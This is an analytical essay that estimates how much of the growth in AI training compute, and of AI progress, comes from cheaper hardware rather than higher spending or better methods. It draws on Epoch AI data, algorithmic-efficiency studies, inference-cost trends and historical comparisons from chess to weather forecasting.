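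Both calculations use the same rate of chip improvement. Better chips account for a larger share of compute growth for the industry as a whole because its total spending has grown more slowly than the cost of the largest training runs, which developers can enlarge with chips they already have.

Combining a rate since 2024 with a rate since 2023 is also risky, as Epoch AI's quarterly sales data show. Adding up the quarters for each year gives the following split, in constant 2025 dollars:

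| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on tracked chips | $39 billion to $120 billion | $120 billion to $196 billion |
| Growth in spending | 3.1-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Growth in performance per dollar | 1.23-fold | 1.91-fold |
| Share of cheaper hardware | 15% | 57% |

The hardware share jumped in 2025 because growth in spending slowed just as Blackwell chips replaced older ones. From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, spending grew 16-fold and performance per dollar 2.5-fold, for a hardware share of 25%. Starting in 2024 raises the share because it leaves out the surge in demand after the release of ChatGPT.

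### Compute grew faster than costs and chip prices imply

Training compute for frontier models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, while Cottier and colleagues found that training costs grew only 2.4-fold a year, which implies that FLOP per dollar grew 1.75-fold a year. But the price-performance of machine learning chips at 32-bit precision grew only 1.38-fold a year. This leaves a factor of 1.27 a year (0.10 orders of magnitude) unexplained, which would compound to almost sevenfold over eight years.

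Shorter number formats are the obvious candidate to explain the gap, since the 32-bit trend leaves out the speed they add. Speed per chip grew about 1.35-fold a year at 32-bit precision. In the formats that developers trained with, it grew 1.41-fold a year measured from 2018 and 1.6-fold a year measured from 2017. The formats therefore added about 0.02 orders of magnitude a year measured from 2018, or 0.07 measured from 2017. They could explain most of the gap for the cost data, which begin in late 2015, but little of it for the years after 2018.

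Epoch AI found that developers also kept their chips busier, with utilization rising about 1.1-fold a year, or 0.04 orders of magnitude. Only 22 models had usable data, and the interval runs from 1.0 to 1.2, so the true gain could be zero. Formats and utilization together would contribute 0.06 to 0.11 orders of magnitude a year, roughly the size of the gap.

Differences between the samples could also explain it. Epoch AI's compute trend excludes the two AlphaGo programs, but the cost study's selection rule would include them. Including them lowers compute growth after 2018 to 3.3-fold a year. Dividing that by the 2.4-fold growth in cost gives 1.38, exactly the growth in 32-bit price-performance. Leaving Google's low-cost TPUs out of the cost trend raises cost growth to 3.0-fold a year, and dividing the 4.2-fold growth in compute by that gives 1.40. These close matches are partly luck, since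 the cost and compute trends still cover different years.

Finally, if costs grew 2.9-fold a year, the top of Cottier and colleagues' interval, FLOP per dollar grew only 1.45-fold a year, which leaves almost no gap to explain. The possible explanations are more than enough to account for the gap, so it is no reason to think that chips became cheaper much faster than the price data show.

Measured in logs and using the 32-bit price trend, cheaper hardware accounts for 22% of the 4.2-fold annual growth. The share is 39% if everything that raised FLOP per dollar counts as cheaper hardware, including number formats, utilization and Google's access to chips at close to manufacturing cost.

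### From AlexNet to GPT-4

According to Epoch AI, AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train in 2012, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 therefore took 45 million times as much compute, an increase of 7.65 orders of magnitude in ten and a half years.

GPT-4's training run cost about $40 million in electricity and lost hardware value. The same method can provide a rough figure for AlexNet. Its developers used two consumer graphics cards, here assumed to cost $500 each. Adding 64% for the rest of the computer gives $1,640. Training for 132 hours would use up about $8 of that value. At 600 watts and 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds $6, for a total of $14. Spending then grew by 6.46 orders of magnitude, leaving 1.19 for FLOP per dollar:

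7.65 = 6.46 + 1.19

Cheaper hardware accounts for 16% of the growth. If the estimate for AlexNet is too low by half, the share rises to about 20%.

| Price basis | AlexNet | GPT-4 | Growth in spending | Share of cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized, AlexNet on consumer cards | $14 | $40 million | 2.9 million-fold | 16% |
| Amortized, AlexNet's cards at five times the price | $46 | $40 million | 870,000-fold | 22% |
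| Cloud rental | $264 | $80 million | 300,000-fold | 28% |
| Full purchase price | $1,640 | $800 million | 490,000-fold | 26% |

The second row replaces AlexNet's consumer cards with hypothetical data-center cards of the same speed. GPT-4's developers paid for fast connections between chips, which AlexNet did not need. Part of the spending growth in the first row therefore comes from buying a more expensive kind of hardware rather than more of the same kind.

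The cloud row assumes that renting a comparable GPU in 2012 cost $1 an hour. Switching from amortized to cloud prices doubles the cost of GPT-4 but makes AlexNet about 19 times as expensive, so spending appears to grow less. Using the amortized cost for AlexNet and the cloud cost for GPT-4 is misleading, and lowers the share of growth attributed to cheaper hardware to 12%.

The 26% share on the full purchase price partly reflects GPT-4's longer run.

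### The comparisons side by side

The table puts all the multi-year comparisons on the same scale. Its ranges come from different prices or definitions and do not include statistical error.

| Comparison | Period | Growth in compute per year | Growth in compute per dollar per year | Share of cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trend with Carey's prices | 2012–2017 | 10.8-fold | 1.21 to 1.78-fold | 8–24% |
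| Notable models with GPU prices | 2010–2024 | 4.1-fold | 1.33 to 1.40-fold | 20–24% |
| Frontier models with GPU prices | 2010–2024 | 5.3-fold | 1.33 to 1.40-fold | 17–20% |
| AlexNet to GPT-4 | 2012–2023 | 5.4-fold | 1.30 to 1.61-fold | 16–28% |
| Frontier compute with Cottier and colleagues' costs | compute from 2018, costs 2016–2023 | 4.2-fold | 1.38 to 1.75-fold | 22–39% |
| Epoch AI's physical factors, adjusted for chip prices | since 2018 | 3.65-fold | 1.27-fold | 19% |
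| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5-fold | 1.32-fold | 30% |
| Epoch AI's latest trends | compute from 2020, prices from 2023 | 5-fold | 1.43 to 1.49-fold | 22–25% |
| All AI chips sold | compute from 2024, prices from 2023 | 2.5-fold | 1.49-fold | 44% |

Cheaper hardware has a high share of the growth for supercomputers and for all chips sold because compute grew more slowly by those measures, neither of which includes the effect of longer training runs. For training runs, the comparisons point to a hardware share of about 15% to 30%. The one higher figure, 39%, depends on counting the unexplained growth in FLOP per dollar as cheaper hardware.

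### The whole period since 1952

Total growth in orders of magnitude is the sum of the growth before and after 2010. Sevilla and colleagues' early trend ends at 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in 2010. Grok 4, the largest known training run, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, an increase of 12.4 orders of magnitude in 15 and a half years.

Cheaper hardware accounts for an estimated 1.9 to 3.2 orders of magnitude of the growth since 2010. The low estimate uses the price trend across all GPUs. The high estimate uses the faster trend for machine learning GPUs and adds the eightfold gain from moving to 16-bit tensor cores. Both extend trends fitted to GPUs from 2006 to 2021.

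| Period | Growth in training compute (orders of magnitude) | Cheaper hardware | Spending per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 9.8 | 7.5 to 11.6 | +2.3 to −1.8 |
| 2010–2025 | 12.4 | 1.9 to 3.2 | +10.5 to +9.2 |
| 1952–2025 | 22.2 | 9.4 to 14.8 | +12.8 to +7.4 |

Over the whole period, cheaper hardware accounts for 42% to 67% of the growth in training compute. Most of the uncertainty comes from the early price data. If spending per run stayed level before 2010, as the evidence on early computers roughly suggests, cheaper hardware accounts for all of the growth in those years and 53% to 59% of the growth over the whole period.

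An increase in spending of nine or ten orders of magnitude since 2010 is plausible because the starting point was tiny. At AlexNet's cost per operation, a run of 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP would cost about half a cent. Grok 4 cost an estimated $500 million, which is 11 orders of magnitude more. That is slightly above the range in the table, as expected, because the starting price comes from inexpensive consumer cards.

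The total also compares a typical system in 2010 with the largest one in 2025. Training compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, and extending the early trend at that rate would add only 9.5 orders of magnitude after 2010. This would imply less growth in spending, and cheaper hardware would account for 61% to 67% of the growth in compute since 1952, again assuming that spending per run stayed level until 2010.

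## How much of AI progress comes from compute at all

Training compute explains only part of AI progress, so the log shares calculated so far apply to the growth in compute and not to progress as a whole. Developers can now match an old model with far less computation than its makers used, because methods and data have improved.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained later image classifiers and found that by 2019 a developer could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute. AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train in 2012, so 1.1 × 10¹⁶ was enough seven years later. Efficiency therefore rose 1.7-fold each year, faster than chip prices fell. A developer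 who used AlexNet's full compute with 2019 methods would have had an effective compute of 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the amount needed to get the same performance with 2012 methods.

Ho and colleagues estimated the same quantity for language models, mostly from published results. They gathered results for over 400 models, of which 231 had all the details they needed: publication date, number of parameters, size of the training dataset and perplexity on one of three standard collections of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text.

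They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error L to its number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods multiply effective N and effective D by constant factors each year, and they fitted those factors to the 231 models. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the product of the two factors is the yearly growth in effective compute. If better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

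The fit implies that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that best predicted the performance of models left out of the fit gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this trend makes training about 22,000 times as efficient. Training compute itself grew about a millionfold, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold:

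10.3 = 6.0 + 4.3 orders of magnitude

More compute accounts for 58% of the growth and better methods for 42%. Exactly nine years of growth at the central rates would give the same shares but smaller gains, 260,000-fold for compute and 7,400-fold for efficiency.

Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide the improvement in performance itself among the factors behind it. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, scale accounts for 81% of the improvement. Across all the pairs of models they compared, scale's share ranges from about 60% to 95% and is generally higher for recent pairs.

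### From a share of compute to a share of progress

If scale supplied about two-thirds of progress and cheaper hardware a quarter of the growth in scale, cheaper hardware supplied about a sixth of progress:

2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, or 17%

Higher spending then accounts for half and better methods for a third. The table repeats the calculation with other estimates. The third and fourth rows combine the endpoints of Ho and colleagues' interval with those of the 15% to 30% range for hardware's share of compute growth.

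| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Scale's share | Hardware's share of scale | Cheaper hardware | Higher spending | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded figures | 67% | 25% | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| Doubling every 8.4 months | 58% | 25% | 15% | 44% | 42% |
| Doubling every 14.3 months | 70% | 30% | 21% | 49% | 30% |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 43% | 15% | 6% | 36% | 57% |
| Tenfold a year, with compute growing 5-fold | 41% | 25% | 10% | 31% | 59% |

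The last row uses a newer guess from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. In it, Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 study, puts progress in methods and data at around tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Using updated data, he also gives a much wider interval for the 2024 result, 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. At 64-fold a year, cheaper hardware could account for as little as 4% of progress.

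The economist Parker Whitfill raised a more basic problem that these ranges don't account for. Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. If laboratories with more compute also have better methods, the fit can attribute the effect of one to the other. Whitfill argued that the true growth rate of efficiency could be as much as nine times slower, and Ho called this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". Slower efficiency growth would raise scale's share of AI progress, and hardware's share would rise toward a quarter.

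Multiplying the shares is exact only when both are log shares. The Shapley figures are shares of performance, so multiplying them by a quarter gives only an approximate share for hardware, 15% to 24%.

For newer models, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes more of the frontier's performance to scale. The study relates the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to training compute, release period and developer. Compute accounts for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best early model, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best late one. Across all 809 models, though, it explains only 32% of the differences in score.

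Both results are possible because the frontier and the rest of the field improved in different ways. The top models' compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry became only 7.5 times as efficient. Below the frontier, the major developers reduced the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score by a factor of 50. Efficiency also varied widely between developers, with Microsoft about 60 times as efficient as the small developers in the sample.

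The 5,000-fold figure looks too high if it compares Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and a 5,000-fold increase would bring that to eight times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run. But even if compute grew only 600-fold, to Grok 4's level, it would still account for about three-quarters, on a log scale, of the combined gain from compute and the 7.5-fold improvement in shared methods.

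### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

All these divisions treat better methods and more compute as separate factors. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by trying to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in experiments. They found that most of the gain doesn't appear in small models.

Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from LSTM networks to transformers, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the individual reductions would predict 21.7. Adding published estimates for innovations not tested in these experiments brings the total to a factor of about 76.

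The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending both trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives an early transformer a 352-fold advantage.

A second change also saves more compute as compute budgets grow. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models, and in 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the amount of data should grow as fast as model size. Following the later advice reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 budget. All the other innovations contribute a further factor of 2.6, so all the changes together reduce it by a factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that depend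 on scale account for 88% of that total.

A developer who kept to a small budget would have missed most of this gain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods improved only about 20-fold. Their figures allow a rough three-way division of progress from 2012 to 2023, using growth in compute of 4.1-fold a year:

10.27 = 6.74 (compute alone) + 1.30 (methods at small scale) + 2.23 (both together)

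The last term, 22% of the total, exists only because developers both had transformers and paid for enough compute to benefit from them. Cheaper hardware accounts for 16% of progress and higher spending for 49% if this term is credited to better methods, or 22% and 65% respectively if it is credited to compute. The choice is a convention, much like the choice of which prices to use when dividing up compute growth.

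The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline model. The efficiency of successively larger modern transformers rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but their advantage over a simpler transformer is a constant factor of two, so measured progress against that baseline is zero.

This study's weakness is its extrapolation. Ho points out that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, while Gundlach and colleagues apply the results to budgets five orders of magnitude larger. A small error in the slope of either curve would change the 352-fold figure considerably. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers but very little time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might scale better than the one in the experiment.

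Better training data may explain much of the remaining gain. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) contrasts Llama 2, which was trained mostly on random web pages, with the newer Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and test-like questions. To test the idea, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using every pairing of seven public datasets and seven published model designs from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold.

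Changing both together cut the compute needed by about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, well short of the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two gains. Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text too, and that many design changes exist mainly to make large training runs possible.

Good data also costs money. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion in a year, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. None of this counts as training spending, so part of the progress attributed to better methods in the table above comes from rising investment in data.

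### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Other fields have longer records of performance and computing power. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected such records for five of them in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. For each field, they fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power and took the fraction of variation the line explains (its R²) as computing power's contribution.

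| Field | Measure of performance | Measure of computing power | Data points | Effect of 10 times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | Positions examined per second | 31 | +242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | FLOP/s | 104 | +246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Error in US temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | FLOP/s of the agency's computers | 18 to 22 | about −⅓ °F | 73–94% |
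| Protein folding | Match with the true structure, from 0 to 100 | Operations used | 5 | +6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil | BP's success rate in exploratory offshore wells | FLOP/s of BP's computers | 33 | +43 percentage points | 85% |

For oil, Thompson and colleagues first removed the general trend over time, because drilling gets harder as companies exhaust the easier sites, so the 85% is a share of what remained. They also planned to study three other oil companies but dropped them for lack of reliable data. The protein result is based on only five systems, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers they checked reported computing power.

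In every field, each equal gain in performance required multiplying computing power by ten or a similar factor. This supports measuring compute on a logarithmic scale and explains why steady improvement has required exponential growth in hardware, spending or both.

The shares probably overstate how much of the progress computing power caused. Performance, computing power and software all improved over the same decades, so a line based on computing power alone also includes the effect of better software. Thompson and colleagues partly accept this, writing that their figures include the algorithm changes needed to use more powerful computers. In chess, the measure of computing power also depends on software, since a more efficient program examines more positions on the same machine.

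Chess also provides direct evidence that software plays more than a small role. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program running on a 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level, which IBM needed Deep Blue's special hardware to reach. This finding is hard to reconcile with a residual of only 12% for everything except computing power.

Thompson and colleagues cite experiments by practitioners as evidence that more computing power causes better results. Weather forecasters, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to find out whether a computer twice as fast would improve the forecast. Owners have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on faster machines, presumably because they expected better results. This evidence shows that computing power helps, but not how much of the past improvement came from it.

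Thompson and colleagues also estimated what some of the systems cost. Spending on hardware for leading chess programs peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and has fallen since, so later programs gained computing power entirely from falling hardware prices. Spending on Go hardware jumped in 2008, when one team started using supercomputers, and again in 2016 with AlphaGo.

### Computation outside the training run

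Thompson and colleagues measured the computation that chess programs and weather models perform while in use. Estimates for language models usually count only the training run, which has become a poorer guide to capabilities since 2024. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute.

Calculations based on final training runs leave out other uses of compute, such as experiments, which took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. Experiments need large computers because small trials can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations that look good at small scale disappoint at large scale. If a developer spends more on experiments and finds a better method, these calculations count the result as algorithmic efficiency.

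Estimates of a model's training compute also leave out the compute used to train other models it learned from. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's own training run suggests an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold, but that run required BERT to be trained first.

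Reinforcement learning presents a different difficulty because few developers disclose how much compute they use for it. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length, had an advantage equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in training compute. But these models also use more compute for every answer.

The philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate these two effects in October 2025. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the company's previous Sonnet model, which he assumed was its starting point. He estimated how much better the reasoning model did when both produced answers of the same length, and attributed the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

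| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first test, the reasoning model used up to 30 times as much text, so each answer cost up to 30 times as much. Even if chips improved by 49% a year, a dollar would buy only about 14% more computation after the four months between the two releases. Almost all the extra computation therefore came from spending more per question.

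Ord's result comes from one pair of models. The newer model needed training to use long answers productively, so the gains from training and from longer answers depend on each other, as better methods and larger budgets do in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Distinguishing the two gains still matters for costs, because a developer pays for training once but for longer answers every time someone uses the model.

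### Rising cost per task and falling prices

Ord extended the argument to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. METR, a research organization, measures the length of the tasks that agents can complete half the time, judged by how long they take humans. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord objected that the growth in this length doesn't account for what the work costs. He found moderate evidence that agents' cost per hour of equivalent human work is rising exponentially. If so, part of the growth in task length comes from spending more on each hour of work.

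Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reached the opposite conclusion by comparing what an agent costs with what a person would cost for the same task. For tasks of the length each model could complete half the time, that ratio did not rise across successive leading models. Capping the agent's budget at 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the trend, and task length still doubled about every three months. An agent's total cost can grow with task length even if its hourly cost does not, and on this evidence, rising hourly costs explain little of METR's trend.

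The price of a fixed capability, meanwhile, has fallen quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run models on three tests between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the amount of text each model read and wrote by the lowest price on offer, so a model that needs longer answers counts as more expensive. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the price of a given score fell as follows:

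| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The software estimate rests on so few models that it is compatible with no fall at all.

Over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, though this trend is based on only five to seven record-setting models per test. The cost of matching a given result can fall while the cost of the best result rises. If this year's best result costs $100, matching it next year might cost $10 to $20, and next year's best result might cost $300 to $1,800.

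Ord's concern holds for some kinds of progress more than others. When *The Price of Progress* holds the cost of running a model constant, scores improve about half as fast on the science test, about 15% more slowly on the mathematics test, and about 20% more slowly on the software test. According to a commenter in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, OpenAI's answer is that the value of better models is growing exponentially along with their costs. Even if the spending pays off for that reason, it would still be a cause of the improvement.

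Falling prices also provide another estimate of what cheaper hardware contributes. *The Price of Progress* assumes that hardware costs fall 30% a year, which makes a given amount of computation 1.43 times cheaper. It compares models that anyone can download and run with all models to estimate the effect of competition, and attributes the remaining decline to better methods, at around 3-fold a year. For the science test this gives:

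5.3 ≈ 1.43 (hardware) × 3.2 (methods) × 1.16 (competition)

Measured in logarithms, cheaper hardware accounts for 21% of the fall in price on the science test and 15% on the mathematics test. These shares are close to the one-sixth calculated from training compute, but they concern the cost of using a model rather than building one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns similarly about the 3-fold gain in methods, which is close to Ho and colleagues' rate for training. It attributes most of the gain in running costs to distillation, so part of that gain again depends on the compute developers used on larger models.

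## Which of the two caused the growth

A "driver" of growth can mean the factor that contributed the largest share, a condition the growth required, or the cause of a change in its pace. Spending has contributed the largest share since 2010, but that doesn't establish whether it was necessary or caused a change in pace. A factor can fit one meaning without fitting another. Every training run needs electricity, for example, but researchers also had electricity in 1960, so it can't explain why compute began to grow faster around 2010.

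### The case for cheaper hardware

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay on 70 years of AI research, Richard Sutton argued that general methods that can use ever more computation, such as search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He called the falling cost of computation the "ultimate reason" for the general methods' success. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, for example, statistical programs that did much more computation beat programs based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton saw the same pattern in chess, Go and computer vision. He thought researchers kept missing it because computing power changes little during a single project, so adding human knowledge looks like the only way to improve.

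Sutton's essay suggests an argument that cheaper hardware caused the growth in training compute, though he doesn't discuss budgets. The core methods of today's AI are old, but they worked only once computation became cheap enough to use them at the scale they needed.

The claim that the methods are old is more accurate for 2012 than for today. AlexNet, from 2012, was similar to but larger than the 1989 network for reading postal codes, and was trained with the same basic procedure. Today's language models use the transformer, introduced in 2017, and part of their progress comes from methods that help only at large scale.

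The claim about prices can be checked using Grok 4. Its training run is the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, whether the cost is calculated from rental prices or from depreciation and electricity. The table shows what the same number of operations would have cost on earlier computers, without adjusting for inflation.

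| Year | Hardware | FLOP per dollar | Cost of Grok 4's training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | 6.3 × 10⁹ | $79 quadrillion |
| 1997 | 250-MIPS computer | 8.8 × 10¹² | $57 trillion |
| 2012 | AlexNet's graphics cards | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | $15 billion |
| 2025 | H100 | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | $490 million |

Training Grok 4 would cost about half of the world's current annual output at 1997 hardware prices, and several hundred times that output at mid-1980s prices. Both figures are underestimates, because they are based on the assumption that the old computers ran without pause and needed only one instruction per operation. No budget could have paid for Grok 4 in the 1990s, so the growth required cheaper hardware.

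The 2012 price of $15 billion is less decisive, because a very determined developer could have paid it. It is a small part of the nearly $1 trillion a year that companies now invest in AI. Getting enough hardware and power would have been harder than paying for the run. Finishing in 100 days would have taken about 110 million of the graphics cards that trained AlexNet. At 244 watts each, they would have drawn about 27 gigawatts, while Epoch AI puts today's largest AI data centers at just under one gigawatt.

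Even where cheaper hardware was necessary, it may not have been enough. Two of Sutton's examples also depended on unusual spending. Deep Blue used IBM's special chess chips, and Epoch AI's first cost study estimates that training the Go program AlphaGo Zero cost $1.5 million, a record that stood for about four years. That figure depends on a disputed estimate of the program's compute. The amount of computation available to a project depends on its budget as well as on prices, even if more "inevitably becomes available", as Sutton writes.

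Cheaper hardware could have been necessary for the growth in training compute without explaining its timing. Computation became cheaper throughout the second half of the twentieth century, but training compute grew slowly for most of that time.

### The case for spending

The argument for spending is based on the fall in the doubling time of training compute around 2010, from about 20 months to about six. If hardware price-performance improved at a steady rate throughout, the acceleration must have come from faster growth in spending.

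Datasets differ on whether price-performance improved at a steady rate. *Trends in GPU price performance* gives a doubling time of 2.46 years for GPUs, almost the same as the 2.32 years it cites for a historical CPU trend. Nordhaus's series is less regular, but its fastest progress came between 1985 and 2006, before growth in training compute accelerated.

The argument holds even if price-performance grew at only a roughly steady rate. Training compute grew by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year between 1952 and 2010, and by 0.61 a year after that for notable models, an increase of 0.44. Price-performance grew by 0.13 to 0.20 orders of magnitude a year in the earlier period and by 0.12 to 0.21 in the later one, where the upper figure includes the gain from 16-bit arithmetic. Its growth rate therefore rose or fell by at most 0.08, so cheaper hardware explains at most about a sixth of the acceleration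 in training compute.

Developers who spent more also needed a way to use the extra chips. According to OpenAI, between 2014 and 2016 the gains from dividing training among more GPUs shrank so quickly that larger runs had limited value. Faster connections between chips and new methods, such as processing very large batches of examples at once, then let developers use more chips effectively. Most of the extra compute came directly from higher spending, but without these advances developers would have had little reason to spend so much on a single run.

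### Whether cheap graphics cards crossed a threshold

A steady trend can cause a sudden change if it crosses a threshold. Suppose a neural network becomes useful only after about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP of training, and a research group will run a computer on one job for a month or two at most. Nobody trains such a network until a computer can finish in that time. Once somebody does, others see that larger networks would be worth paying for, and spending rises quickly. In that case most of the later growth comes from spending, but cheaper hardware determines when that growth starts.

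The training time for AlexNet fits this account well. A 250-MIPS computer from 1997 would have needed 60 years to perform the 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP used in training. According to *Benchmarking Contemporary Deep Learning Hardware and Frameworks* (2019), Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX, released in November 2006, had a peak speed of 346 billion FLOP/s. At 33% utilization, one of these cards would have needed 48 days, ignoring its limited memory. AlexNet's developers needed less than a week with two newer cards.

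The switch from CPUs to GPUs also gave researchers a one-time gain. In an early test on handwritten digits, reported in the same survey, Nvidia's GeForce 6800 Ultra ran neural networks 3.3 times as fast as a 3 GHz Pentium 4. That speedup equals about four years of ordinary progress in price-performance if the two chips cost about the same. According to OpenAI, few machine learning researchers used GPUs before 2012, so the gain may have reached many of them around the time training compute began to grow faster.

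A developer with enough money could have bought the computation needed to train AlexNet by 2007. The larger of two word-counting language models from that year took three times as much compute as AlexNet, though its training was much easier to divide among processors. Researchers in 2007 therefore lacked a neural network that they expected to justify such a run, and a practical way to train it on many machines.

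A threshold also explains the beginning of the surge better than its continuation. Spending on the largest runs kept rising severalfold a year for more than a decade after AlexNet, so developers must have expected each larger run to be worth its cost. Cheap graphics cards probably influenced when deep learning took off, but it is hard to estimate by how many years because there is only one takeoff to study.

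A separate objection is that manufacturers redesigned chips for AI after 2012. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-center GPUs doubled every 1.43 years in 16-bit arithmetic, but only every 2.05 to 3.79 years in the 64-bit arithmetic common in scientific computing. Over ten years, those rates would multiply 16-bit speed by 130 and 64-bit speed by 6 to 29. Pilz and colleagues estimate that support for shorter number formats raised price-performance by up to a factor of ten.

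Nvidia added 16-bit arithmetic and tensor cores only after deep learning had become an important market, so the gains from these features are partly a result of AI investment. They can't have caused the acceleration around 2010, because they came several years later.

### Freezing one factor at a time

Another way to compare the two factors is to estimate how large a training run could have been in 2025 if one of them had stayed at its 2012 level. With price-performance unchanged, the size would be Grok 4's $490 million divided by AlexNet's cost per operation, and with spending unchanged, it would be AlexNet's budget divided by Grok 4's cost per operation.

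AlexNet's cost is uncertain, so the table uses three of the estimates from the comparison with GPT-4.

| Estimate of AlexNet's cost | Largest run with 2012 price-performance | Largest run with 2012 spending |
|---|---|---|
| $14 (consumer cards) | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 30 times smaller than Grok 4 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 35 million times smaller |
| $46 (cards at five times the price) | 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 100 times smaller | 4.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 11 million times smaller |
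| $264 (cloud rental) | 8.7 × 10²³ FLOP, 570 times smaller | 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 1.9 million times smaller |

If hardware price-performance had stayed at its 2012 level, the largest training run in 2025 would have used more compute than GPT-3 but less than GPT-4. That would have put the frontier two to five years behind where it actually was.

If spending had stayed at its 2012 level, the frontier would have been about ten years behind. OpenAI's worked examples include the image classifier VGG from 2014, at 8.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the speech recognition system Deep Speech 2 from 2015, at 2.6 × 10¹⁹, and the image classifier Xception from 2016, at 4.5 × 10²⁰. All three runs that would have been possible with frozen spending fall within that range.

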